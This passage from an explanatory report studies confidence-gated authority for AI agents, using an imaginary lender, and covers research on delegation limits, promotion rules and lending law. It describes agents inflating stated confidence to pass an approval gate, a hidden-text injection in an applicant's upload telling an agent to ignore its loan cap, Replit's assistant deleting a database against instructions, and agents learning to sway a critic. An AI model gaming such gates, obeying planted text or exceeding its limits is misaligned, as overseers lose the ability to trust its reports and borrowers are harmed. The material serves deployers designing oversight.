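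This makes inflation worse than ordinary overconfidence. Recalibration can correct an agent whose confidence is ten points too high on every file, but it cannot separate files of different quality once the agent has given them the same figure. Recalibrating 95% to 79.1% would still avoid the large loss, but then every file would go to an officer.

#### Does the agent have to know its own chances?

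The derivation assumes that the agent knows p exactly and chooses the report that brings the most reward. Lovén and colleagues argue that training strengthens whatever earned more reward, so reports just above the threshold could become common even if a language model never deliberately works out which report is best.

Some kinds of training may not teach the agent to exaggerate. Suppose the gate requires 95% confidence. If the agent raises its report from 84% to 85%, it receives a small penalty and the gate still blocks it. Training that only explores nearby reports could leave an honest agent honest, because the agent has to try reports of 95% or more before training can reward them. A gradual gate, where the chance of approval rises smoothly with confidence, removes this protection because even a small exaggeration makes approval slightly more likely.

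The result also depends on approval never lowering the agent's reward, since R lies between 0 and 1. The lender could instead set the agent's reward equal to the lender's gain. Acting alone saves a $50 review but risks a $1,000 mistake, so at p = 0.84 the average gain is $50 − 0.16 × $1,000 = −$110. The agent would then have no reason to inflate its reported confidence. But the lender would need to know the outcomes and their costs during training, and loan outcomes are often late or missing.

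#### Can the lender raise the threshold?

A deployer that expects inflation could set the gate higher to compensate. Suppose the lender wants to pass only files with a true chance of at least 95%. Lovén and colleagues show that the right gate is then

0.95 + √(w_A R / w_C)

If w_A R / w_C is 0.0016, the gate should be set at 99%. An agent with a 95% chance does as well by reporting 99% as by reporting honestly, while one with a 94% chance does better by reporting honestly. The gate therefore lets through the right files, even though some of the reports are false.

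This works only up to a ratio of 0.0025, where the gate reaches 100%. At 0.0121, the formula gives 106%, which no agent can report. Even a gate at 100% would then pass any file with a true chance of at least 89%. The formula also assumes the same reward for every task, so a single threshold may not be enough when rewards differ.

The lender could also look for inflated confidence by comparing the agent's reports with results. By the paper's formula, about 500 checked decisions are enough to detect a gap of 11 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the gap. The lender's 600 files at 95% would therefore be enough to detect a gap of that size, but not to explain it. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many decisions. A cluster of reports exactly at the threshold would look suspicious, although an agent that tends to report round numbers might produce one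 too.

### The 540-configuration experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions with Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 tasks: 40 in arithmetic and mathematics, 30 factual questions and 30 short programs. They didn't train the model. For each task, they generated up to 32 answers and used a formula to select one:

score = −w_C(r − y)² + w_A × (1 if r is at or above the threshold, otherwise 0)

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The experiment covered six values for the number of answers, six ratios of w_A to w_C from 0 to 4, and three thresholds. Each combination was repeated with five random seeds, for a total of 540 configurations.

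When passing the gate earned no reward, selecting from 32 answers halved the Brier score (lower is better) compared with taking a single answer, so selection alone doesn't harm calibration. With the largest reward for passing, the Brier score of the selected answers was 41% worse than with no reward.

The selected answers also clustered just above the threshold. This was clearest with a threshold of 70%, on tasks where the model's true success rate was lower. In that case, 65.8% of the selected answers had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 18.6% when there was only one answer. Selecting at random gave 19.2%, so having more answers to choose from didn't cause the cluster. All five of the paper's predictions held for Qwen and for two other small models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B.

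These results are weaker evidence than their consistency suggests. The formula adds a bonus for any confidence above the threshold, so we would expect it to select answers above the threshold. The experiment measures the effect on real model output, but it doesn't show that an agent would learn to exaggerate during training, which Lovén and colleagues leave as an open question.

The experiment measured confidence as the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities, rather than the confidence the model stated. The researchers had tried stated confidence first, but it was 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest, which left almost no variation to analyse. The formula also required knowing whether each answer was correct, which a deployer seldom knows when it has to decide. The researchers changed two of the five statistical tests after initially settling on them, though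 they published both versions.

### What could the gate use instead?

There are several replies to these problems, and they don't all answer the same one.

| Reply | Agent doesn't act on its confidence | Training rewards inflated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence still ranks decisions | Answers it if software applies the threshold | Doesn't answer it |
| The agent wasn't trained on that reward | Doesn't answer it | Answers it while this remains true |
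| Someone or something else estimates the confidence | Answers it | Answers it if the agent can't influence the estimate |
| A rule fixed in advance sets the limits | Answers it | Answers it if the agent can't alter the facts the rule uses |

An agent's confidence can be too high and still rank its decisions usefully by how likely they are to be right. If software applies a cut-off chosen from past accuracy, it doesn't matter whether the agent would have acted on its own figure. How well this works depends on the task. The ranking was good at the end of the research tasks in *Last Step Matters* but close to chance on the finished code in Kaddour's study, and no cut-off would give the lender a group of decisions with 95% accuracy. An agent that inflated its figures to pass the cut-off would also destroy even a good ranking.

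Rewarding an agent for approval gives it an incentive to inflate its stated confidence, and a calibration score only limits that incentive. Without the score, the agent would gain by exaggerating whenever its true chance of success was below the threshold. Lovén and colleagues say that the common methods of training on human preferences contain no calibration score, and that models trained this way can become overconfident because people prefer confident-sounding answers. But if a lender adds a gate to a finished model, the model has no opportunity to learn from that gate. For most deployers today, this probably answers the trilemma, though it does nothing about overconfidence the model already has or about agents that fail to act on their confidence.

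The reply could stop being true even if nobody decides to train the agent on approvals. Suppose the lender tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that has a good calibration score and gets the most files through the gate. The lender has then selected for both, much as the formula in the experiment did. It would be safer to choose the prompt by accuracy and calibration, and only then count how many files pass.

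Another option is to take the confidence figure from a separate estimator, such as a calibrator that reads the whole run. Lovén and colleagues analyse a critic rewarded only for calibration (w_A = 0). Its reward, −w_C(r − p)², is highest when it reports p, so inflating the figure would lower its reward. Because the gate uses the critic's figure, it also doesn't matter whether the agent would act on its own.

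The proof assumes that the critic knows the agent's true chance of success, but real critics often don't. In Kaddour's coding study, even separate reviewers greatly overrated the finished changes. Small errors matter most near the threshold, where the share of files wrongly let through grows in proportion to the size of the error. A critic that relies on the agent's written explanation can also be swayed by it. If training rewards the agent for getting past the critic, the agent may learn to write more persuasive explanations instead of making better decisions.

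The lender can also ignore the agent's confidence and fix in advance what the agent may do. It might let the agent approve loans up to a certain amount for existing customers whose income their employer has confirmed, and send everything else to an officer. The agent can't widen its authority by reporting higher confidence, because the rule doesn't use it. Lovén and colleagues describe a more complicated version that combines a fixed list of permitted actions with honest reports of confidence. This version keeps the full value of the work if whoever takes over the remaining tasks does them well, but it needs a way to enforce honest reporting, which their proof assumes exists.

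A fixed rule is cruder than a good estimate because it treats every file within its limits alike. The lender would still have to check that the agent is accurate enough on those files. The rule also has to use facts from a source the agent doesn't control. If the agent records the applicant's income and misreads a fortnightly payslip as weekly, it doubles the income, which could get the file past an income limit whatever confidence the agent states.

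## How do deployers narrow an agent's authority, and when do they widen it again?

Narrowing an overconfident agent's authority can reduce the damage when the agent is wrong, or restrict it to cases where its confidence and accuracy are close. It doesn't make the agent less overconfident, so an agent that states 95% confidence but is right on 84% of files will still state 95% after its authority is narrowed.

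Capping the number of decisions an agent can make reduces the damage from its mistakes. In the imaginary lender's top group, the agent made 96 mistakes in 600 decisions, which cost $96,000. If the lender had let it decide only 20 of those files a day and officers had noticed the problem after five days, the agent would have made about 16 mistakes, costing $16,000.

Keeping the agent to easier cases works only if its mistakes are concentrated in files that the lender can recognise in advance. Suppose 150 of those 600 applicants were self-employed and the lender sent them all to officers. For the agent to be right on 95% of the other 450, at least 74 of its 96 mistakes would have to be among those 150, an error rate of about half. A lender that finds such a pattern in its old files should confirm it on new ones, because checking enough groups will usually turn up one that looks safe by luck.

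### Limits a lender can set

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions an agent may take without asking. In their main example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip. It may hold a fare and draft a notification on its own if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra cost is at most $200. It must ask a person about increases close to the cap and escalate international trips. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

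A lender has similar options:

| Limit | Example | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools | The agent can open payslips and credit files but can't change any record | A wrong summary that misleads an officer |
| Drafting without sending | It writes the approval letter, and an officer sends it | An officer sending the letter unread |
| Amount cap | It approves loans of up to $1,500 | Many small bad loans |
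| Excluded applicants | Self-employed applicants go to an officer | Mistakes about who is self-employed |
| Approval before effect | An officer confirms each loan before the money leaves | Mistakes that the officer also misses |
| Rate limit | It decides no more than 20 files a day | Up to 20 mistakes a day |
| Expiry | Its authority ends with the quarter unless somebody renews it | Mistakes made before then |

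Limits on single actions can fail when an agent combines several actions. An agent with a cap of $1,500 per loan could lend $6,000 to one applicant by approving four loans, so the lender would also need a cap per customer. Armesto and Kolb therefore add rules for whole sequences of actions. In one of their examples, an institution lets a person draft a payment instruction or approve a payment, but not both in the same workflow.

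The information an officer needs before approving an agent's proposal also depends on what the officer has to judge. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, advises showing the agent's confidence when the officer is judging whether a recommendation is correct. It considers that confidence less useful when the officer is deciding whether to allow a high-risk action, because the agent wouldn't have proposed an action it thought was wrong. For those decisions, AWS recommends independent checks, such as whether the action is unusual or breaks a policy.

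This is a vendor's advice about its own products, but the second part fits the evidence on agents that act against their own stated doubts. The first part holds only if confidence separates good recommendations from bad ones. At the lender, where the AUROC is 0.60, confidence would help the officer very little. How carefully officers check is a separate problem, and it affects the downsides of every limit in the table.

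### Why software should enforce the limits

A deployer can write a limit into the agent's prompt or build it into the systems the agent uses. A limit in the prompt works only if the agent follows it. Replit's assistant deleted a database despite instructions forbidding it, and Wang and colleagues found that telling models to abstain when they weren't confident enough made almost no difference. A loan applicant could upload a document with hidden text telling the agent to ignore its loan cap. If the payment system blocks every loan above $1,500 from the agent's account, the cap holds even when the agent ignores its instructions or is tricked.

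Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) make a similar distinction in *AI-GRACE*, a method for planning how an organisation will deploy an agent. A guardrail inspects the agent's inputs and outputs and blocks anything that seems to break a policy, but it can miss violations. They recommend that deployers also enforce serious prohibitions, where feasible, in a way that doesn't depend on how the agent interprets them. For example, a data service can check the agent's identity and refuse to release a protected record. They also note that every added control brings delay, cost and new ways to fail. They illustrate the method with a fictional retail bank and haven't tested it on a real deployment.

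The software is safer with a list of permitted actions than with a list of forbidden ones. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, tested this with a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. An order for Nvidia shares went through because the agent had permission to buy selected shares. The software refused an options order because it was outside the permitted scope, and a structured derivative because nobody had authorised it. A list of forbidden actions would have stopped the derivative only if somebody had thought of it beforehand. If the lender gave its agent a new tool for refinancing existing loans, the software would block the tool until somebody added it to the list of permitted actions.

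The software also has to check the limit when the action takes effect. Suppose the lender cuts the agent's cap from $10,000 to $1,500 at noon, while an $8,000 loan that the agent approved that morning is still waiting in the payment queue. Shajari's system numbers each version of an agent's authority, attaches the current number to every approval, and rejects any approval whose number is out of date. The agent can then ask again under the new limits. In the prototype this worked at a gateway on the same machine, but the tests didn't cover an outside service that might already have received the order.

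Software can't enforce every rule in this way. Shajari warns that writing a requirement into the system doesn't protect anyone if the system can't reliably observe whether the agent has met it. A payment system can compare a loan with a cap, but the agent has to judge whether the applicant can comfortably afford the repayments, and it may get that wrong.

### Separate ratings for capability and permission

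*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil decides which limits an agent should have. Reviewers first rate what the agent can do, from C1 for a model that returns a result when called to C5 for a system that could run an entire operation. That rating sets the highest permission level the agent could have. The reviewers then choose the actual level, from A1 to A5, by considering the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions and who would be accountable.

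Applied to a lender, the five levels of permission might look like this:

| Level | What people do | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Call the agent for single tasks | An officer asks it to work out an applicant's monthly income |
| A2, "instructions on" | Ask for advice and make the decision | It recommends a loan, and the officer decides |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervise, and approve actions or be able to reverse them | It prepares the loan, and an officer approves the payment |
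| A4, "mind on" | Set goals and limits without approving each step | It approves loans below a cap on its own |
| A5, "mind off" | Set policies in advance | It runs lending under the lender's policies |

Zheng and colleagues expect most real agents to stay between A1 and A3. In their two examples from ExxonMobil, the agent has one level less permission than its capability would allow.

The first agent finds gaps in data from drilling sensors and starts jobs to fill them. Its capability is C4, but it operates at A3 because a bad repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the repaired data. The second agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. Its capability is C3, but it operates at A2 and only gives advice. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent answer, and if engineers install wrong-sized equipment in a well, they can't undo the mistake.

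These decisions depend mostly on whether people can verify the agent's work and reverse its actions. They don't use the agent's stated confidence. By that reasoning, a lending agent should probably stay at A2 for approvals, since it takes years to see whether a borrower repays, and a lender can't easily recover money that the borrower has spent. The same agent might operate at A3 or A4 when it asks applicants for missing documents, because an unnecessary request does little harm.

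The account comes from the company that runs the agents and includes no error rates, so it can't show whether the lower levels prevented any harm. Zheng and colleagues also leave measuring how much reviewers' ratings differ to later work. They say an organisation could move an agent to a higher level as its confidence grows and its methods for reversing mistakes improve, but they don't say how much evidence that would require.

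### Promotion from a record of corrections

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a more exact rule for widening an agent's authority. The agent has a separate level of authority for each skill, so a lending agent could request documents on its own while officers still reviewed every approval it drafted. At first the agent only observes. It then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, and later prepares actions that a person must approve. At the highest level, it acts on its own under monitoring.

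The rule uses the correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct in a window W of consecutive outputs:

ρ(W) = (1/|W|) × Σ c(x)

Here |W| is the number of outputs in the window, and c(x) is 1 if output x needed a correction and 0 if it didn't. After the first drafting tier, which needs only a person's authorisation, the agent moves up a tier when it meets these conditions:

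- Its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- Its correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
- If the deployer has a reliable automatic score for quality, a large enough share of the outputs reaches the minimum score.
- A person explicitly authorises the promotion.

The agent automatically loses a tier if its correction rate rises above another limit or if its inputs differ too much from those it has handled before. It makes sense to demote more readily than to promote, because an unnecessary review costs the lender far less than a wrong decision.

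Taken literally, the first condition would permanently block promotion for an agent that was perfect from the start, because an agent that needed no corrections three windows ago can't improve on that record.

The second condition depends on the size of the window, which Weber and Taneja don't specify. If the lender used windows of 20 decisions and allowed at most one correction in each, an agent that was right on only 84% of files would meet the limit by luck about 15% of the time.

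Weber and Taneja point out that a low correction rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped checking carefully. If an officer noticed only half of the mistakes, an agent with 90% accuracy would appear to have 95%. They recommend slipping in some outputs with known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

The problem is worse at the highest tier, where people intervene only when something seems wrong. The correction rate could fall after a promotion simply because fewer people are checking. For automatic demotion to work, the lender would have to keep reviewing a random sample. If officers reviewed one file in 20, they would reach 59 reviews only after the agent had decided 1,180 files.

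The published pilot didn't test any of these rules for promotion or demotion. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition. One model wrote the answers, and another scored them on qualities such as tone and practicality. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received a structured account of how a professional works. It fell to 0.930 when the prompts moved to a new topic and returned to 0.957 when the system changed its method. Weber and Taneja report no margins of error.

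### Authority that changes with its evidence

Shajari's proposal lets a deployer change one part of an agent's authority without changing the rest. These parts include the maximum value of an action, how independently the agent works, whether it operates on live or simulated systems, and whether a person must approve its actions. A person sets a ceiling for all of them, and the software adjusts the limits below it.

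Deployers adjust an agent's authority based on whether the evidence about the agent is still valid and whether it applies to the current situation. Suppose a lender's agent has tested well on salaried applicants, and the lender then begins to accept self-employed applicants. The test result is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the new applicants. The lender could keep the agent's authority over salaried applicants and require approval for the others.

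Deployers can narrow an agent's authority when conditions change, even if the agent itself stays the same. One test kept the model, prompt and tools constant while a simulated market moved from normal conditions to ones the agent's evaluation hadn't covered. The software reduced the agent's authority, then restored it when the market returned to normal. In a similar worked example, the agent loses permission to trade live on its own but can still analyse shares and propose small orders for a person to approve. A lender might respond to a sudden rise in unemployment by lowering the agent's cap while still letting it collect documents.

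In other tests, the software ignored a change that had nothing to do with the agent's authority, and produced different limits for two deployers with different policies. Together, the tests show that the software follows its rules in one simulated setting, but not that the rules would prevent losses. Shajari, an independent researcher, also didn't test gradual widening, in which an agent earns more authority than it had before. The method can respond only to changes that somebody has connected to the evidence, so if nobody had recorded that the lender's test result assumed low unemployment, the agent's authority wouldn't change.

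### How many decisions does a promotion need?

A deployer can calculate the smallest amount of evidence that would justify a promotion. If an agent has accuracy a, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting n decisions in a row right is aⁿ. The lender's threshold is 95%, so it wants a test that an agent with 95% accuracy or less would rarely pass. If "rarely" means at most 5% of the time, then

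0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The agent therefore needs to make 59 correct decisions in a row. An agent with exactly 95% accuracy would do this 4.85% of the time, and one with the 84% accuracy of the lender's top group would do it about three times in 100,000 attempts.

The test is hard on good agents too. An agent with 99% accuracy would fail it 45% of the time. A lender can make the test fairer by allowing a few mistakes in a larger sample. Each row of this table gives the same protection against an agent with 95% accuracy:

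| Mistakes allowed | Decisions needed | Chance that an agent with 97% accuracy passes | Chance that an agent with 99% accuracy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 23% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 28% | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 32% | 93% |

The lender has to choose a row before it sees the results. If it kept testing an agent that was exactly 95% accurate, using a new batch of 59 each time, the agent would have about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 batches. The same thing would happen if the lender tested 14 groups of applicants and promoted the agent for whichever group passed.

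Larger loans need much more evidence. With a $50 review and a wrong approval that loses the full amount, the earlier formula for the escalation threshold gives these requirements:

| Loan amount | Accuracy needed to approve alone | Correct approvals needed without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 96.7% | 89 |
| $10,000 | 99.5% | 598 |
| $50,000 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

Raising the cap from $1,500 to $10,000 would therefore take nearly seven times as much evidence. The 89 approvals of small loans might not count toward the larger total, because bigger loans can involve different documents and applicants.

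These figures also assume that the test files are a random sample of the files the agent would decide alone. A perfect record on existing customers is little evidence about new ones. If all 59 files came from one employer and had identical payslips, the lender would have tested little more than whether the agent can read that payslip. The test also can't show whether borrowers will repay.

The lender can collect the evidence without giving the agent any authority. For each file, the agent makes a decision that has no effect while an officer decides independently, and the lender compares the two. This takes no extra time from the officers, since they would be deciding those files anyway.

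### Why a model update should reset the count

The 59 decisions are evidence about one combination of model, prompt and tools. Changing any of them creates a different agent, which the old record may not describe. Even a small change can matter. When Li and colleagues repeated their test of Jev after five days, its decisions had changed on 3.7% of cases. If a lending agent with 97% accuracy changed that many decisions, all for the worse, its accuracy would fall to 93.3%, below the lender's threshold. Its accuracy might improve instead, but the lender can't tell without checking.

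Two of the proposals already treat old evidence this way. Shajari's software reduced the trading agent's authority when another model replaced the tested one. Cuneo and colleagues accept earlier test results only where the test conditions still hold, and ask for a new evaluation before any important change.

An agent that learns from its work makes this harder. Weber and Taneja's system stores each correction and uses it to guide later outputs, so the agent changes slightly over a window. A lender could switch off this learning during the test and treat the next batch of stored corrections as an update.

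The lender can avoid a months-long reset by giving the new version tools that can't send or change anything and running it on saved files that an officer has already decided. These files should resemble current applications, and the lender shouldn't have used them to write the prompt.

A hosted model can change without the lender's knowledge. To detect a change, the lender could run the same 100 files every day and check whether any decisions differ. If the model changed 3.7% of its decisions, the lender would have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one difference. Some models' decisions vary from run to run even without an update, so the lender would first need to know how many differences are normal.

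### What deployers say they do

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners, held in March and April 2026, about how their organisations use AI to build software. One was an engineering lead at a retail bank whose explicit policy is to keep people involved, so the AI suggests a solution and a person approves it. The engineering lead described a trustworthy process as one that performs as planned, leaves an audit trail and lets people trace what happened.

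A practitioner at a payments company described adopting AI one step at a time and testing its behaviour at each step. Another, who modernises software for large companies, said, "I don't trust AI at all", and relies on human checks, risk assessments and quality gates. A telecoms architect wants one AI system to write the code and another to write the guardrails that constrain it, for the same reason that developers shouldn't be the only people to test their own work.

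An engineering consultant gave an example of widening authority too soon, in which engineers increased an underwater vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the full cycle of controlled tests. In a later test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its emergency cut-off stopped it. The vehicle's earlier record didn't cover the autonomy the engineers had added.

These interviews and ExxonMobil's account suggest that deployers set limits mainly by judging what could go wrong and whether people could catch it. Neither source covers lending decisions; the retail bank's policy is for software development, and a bank might be stricter or more lenient with an agent that handles loan applications. The interviewees were also describing their own organisations, and their staff may act differently when busy.

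### Legal limits on automated lending

A lender might not be free to let an agent decide alone, even if the agent is perfectly calibrated. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk (Leaseurope, 2026). The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley (2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

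One of those duties concerns human oversight. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limitations, override their outputs and stop them. It also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every loan, so an agent can decide some applications alone if someone can supervise it effectively.

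EU data protection law already applies and is stricter about individual decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's introductory text gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person affected can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

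Limiting the agent to recommendations may not avoid Article 22. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. An agent that only recommends rejections could fall under the same reasoning if officers almost always follow its recommendations. Article 22 therefore affects the first authority the agent would receive under the cost calculation, which is to reject small applications alone before it can approve any.

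In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on the use of models, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), with two other regulators, and it is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

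The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving" (American Banker, 2026). It can therefore cover a bank's conventional credit model but not an agent that uses the model's score. The guidance still tells banks to use their own risk management to determine controls for tools outside its scope, as quoted in *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Roval AI. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, and said they wouldn't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

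The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the Act, has no longer recognised claims based only on a policy's unequal effects, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. Treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic remains illegal, so a lender should be careful about which applicants it excludes from the agent's authority. If it sent everyone above a certain age to an officer and those applicants waited longer for their loans, the limit might be discriminatory.

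Regulation B also requires a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant, generally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them, and the reasons must be those that led to the decision. Giving accurate reasons is difficult for an agent built on a language model, because its explanation may not match how it reached its estimate, as AlMarri and colleagues found with Gemma. A lender that copied such an explanation into its notice could give the applicant a false reason, even if the refusal was correct.

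## How much usefulness does a narrower authority cost?

Each decision an agent may not make alone creates work for someone else. Once the imaginary lender had corrected its agent's confidence, its cheapest policy was to pay officers $50,000 to review all 1,000 files. It can spend less only by finding files on which the agent is almost always right and skipping their review. It should also check whether the reviews are worth paying for, since its calculation so far assumes that officers never make mistakes.

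### Accuracy against coverage

An agent's coverage is the share of decisions it handles without escalating. To find out how accurate the agent would be at each level of coverage, a deployer sorts past decisions from the most confident to the least. It then lets the agent keep more and more of them in that order, and works out the accuracy of the ones kept so far. For the lender, this gives three points on a curve:

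| Files the agent keeps | Coverage | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those rated at 95% | 60% | 504 of 600 | 84% |
| Those rated at 80% or more | 90% | 729 of 900 | 81% |
| All | 100% | 791 of 1,000 | 79.1% |

The curve is almost flat, since withholding 40% of decisions from the agent raises its accuracy on the rest by only about five points. If the agent were always less confident in its wrong decisions than in its right ones, accuracy would be 100% up to a coverage of 79.1% and then fall. Accuracy would be 79.1% at every level of coverage if the agent's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right.

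The lender also gains nothing by going below 60%, because it could only choose at random among the 600 files in the top group.

### How much could each system automate?

General language models can have the same problem on a larger scale. *Beveridge* (Jothi, 2026) introduces a family of small decision models that, like Jev, read a document and return a probability for each possible answer. Jothi compared two of them with Jev and five general models on 10,238 answers to questions about business documents and unsafe requests. The general models had to write a probability for every option. He then calculated how many answers each system could automate while keeping at least 95%, or at least 90%, of the automated answers correct.

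| System | Accuracy on all answers | Automated at 95% accuracy | Automated at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beveridge-Large-C | 87.0% | 76% | 93% |
| Beveridge-Pro-C | 86.0% | 69% | 90% |
| Jev | 81.1% | 59% | 77% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 81.4% | 0% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.2% | 0% | 71% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 78.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 71.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 68.7% | 0% | 0% |

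Jev and gpt-oss were about equally accurate, but at the stricter target Jev could automate 59% of the answers and gpt-oss none. Each general model gave the same top confidence to between 23% and 67% of its answers. A cut-off can't separate answers with identical confidence, so they have to be automated together. In all five models, fewer than 95% of these top-confidence answers were correct, so accuracy was below the target even at the strictest cut-off, and no looser cut-off could reach it.

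The zeros make the general models look worse than they are. A model that is right on 94% of its top block gets 0% coverage at a target of 95%, but could get most of its answers through at a target of 94%. Roughly the same thing happened to gpt-oss and Gemma between the two columns. Breaking the ties with a second signal, such as token probabilities, might also give them some coverage at 95%.

Jothi built the winning models, and more than half of the answers come from a test he generated. The comparison leaves out the leading closed models, and the general models it includes answered with little or no reasoning and in a single prompt format. Jothi advises against using Beveridge for consequential decisions, which would include loans. The result is better evidence about tied confidence than about which model a lender should buy.

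#### What an average conceals

An agent can reach high coverage at a good average accuracy and still get some types of decision badly wrong. On Jothi's generated documents, Beveridge-Large-C was right 93% of the time. It scored 96% or more on 16 of the 19 kinds of question, but only 27% when asked how late an invoice was paid. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 35%. A lender would want to know about such a weakness before letting a similar model judge repayment histories.

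Lowering the target also costs more than it seems to. When the target falls from 95% to 90%, Beveridge-Large-C's coverage rises from 76% to 93% of answers. The accuracy of the extra 17% is roughly

(0.93 × 0.90 − 0.76 × 0.95) / (0.93 − 0.76) = 0.68

So about a third of the extra answers are wrong. They get through because the easier answers keep the average up.

The lender could make the same mistake with its 95% escalation threshold, which applies to each file and not to the average. If the agent is right on 95% of the files it keeps, the lender only breaks even. To save money, the lender has to escalate every group of files on which the agent would be right less than 95% of the time. The agent's average accuracy on the remaining files will then be above 95%.

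### Winning files back with a better signal

Suppose the lender finds a signal that splits the 600 files rated at 95% in half. It might come from a calibrator that reads the whole run, or from a simple check such as whether the employer confirmed the applicant's income. The agent is right on 98% of one half (294 files) and 70% of the other (210 files). These still add up to 504 correct decisions, so the agent hasn't become better at judging loans.

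The lender can now let the agent keep the 300 files in the better half. Its six mistakes cost $6,000, and reviewing the other 700 files costs $35,000. The total is $41,000, which is $9,000 less than reviewing everything.

Recalibration alone couldn't have done this, because it left the 600 files in one group. The split improves discrimination, raising the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70 if the lender ranks the four groups by their accuracy.

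The saving depends on both the size of the group and how far its accuracy is above the threshold. For n files with accuracy a, it is

n × ($50 − (1 − a) × $1,000)

At $30 per file, the lender saves $9,000 on the 300 files. A group of 100 files with no mistakes would save $5,000, and a group of 500 files with 95% accuracy would save nothing. If the lender loosened its rule to let the agent also decide 45 of the files on which it is right 75% of the time, the agent's average accuracy would still be 95%. But each of those 45 files would cost $250 in expected mistakes instead of $50 for a review, which would cancel the entire $9,000 saving.

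Six mistakes in 300 decisions is fairly strong evidence, since an agent with 95% accuracy would make six or fewer less than 1% of the time. If the lender tried many signals before it found this one, it should still confirm the split on new files.

The agent is right on 79.1% of files, but its coverage is only 30%. With a perfect signal, it would keep all 791 files it gets right and send only its 209 mistakes to officers, at a total cost of $10,450. That is $39,550 less than full review, and the lender's better signal saves $9,000 of that amount.

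### Does handing over help?

So far, the lender has assumed that a file is safe once an officer has it. That may be far from true when a person or a stronger system takes over a long task from an agent. The agent may already have made a mistake that nobody can undo, or the task may be impossible to finish.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, studied when it helps to hand over a failing task. Their main experiments used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, with two small open models as agents. They replayed each attempt up to a chosen point and then tried all three options from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert program, and quitting. Ordinary records contain the result of only one option, so researchers can't use them to tell whether another would have been better.

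Success was worth 1 point, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for each step and each handover. The researchers scored every policy by its regret, which is how much worse its choices turned out than the best available ones:

Regret = (1/N) × Σ (points from the best option − points from the chosen option)

N is the number of choices the policy had to make. The lender could calculate regret in dollars. The best choices in hindsight would have cost $10,450. Reviewing every file costs $50,000, so that policy's regret is $39,550, or $39.55 per file. With the better signal, regret is $30.55 per file. No real policy can reduce regret to zero, because nobody knows in advance which decisions are wrong, but regret is still a fair way to compare two policies on the same files.

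Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agents' confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 even after the researchers chose new cut-offs. Platt scaling keeps the attempts in the same order of confidence, so the new cut-offs could only divide them in the same ways as before.

No cut-off on the chance of failure could distinguish attempts that should be handed to an expert from those that should be abandoned. When a separate estimate put that chance above 70%, handing over was the best choice 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time. An expert could rescue some of these attempts but not others, and the chance of failure was high in both cases.

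Zhang and colleagues then trained the same kind of predictor on the same information to predict the points from handing over instead of the chance of failure. Regret fell from 0.513 to 0.094.

#### A test with a real handover

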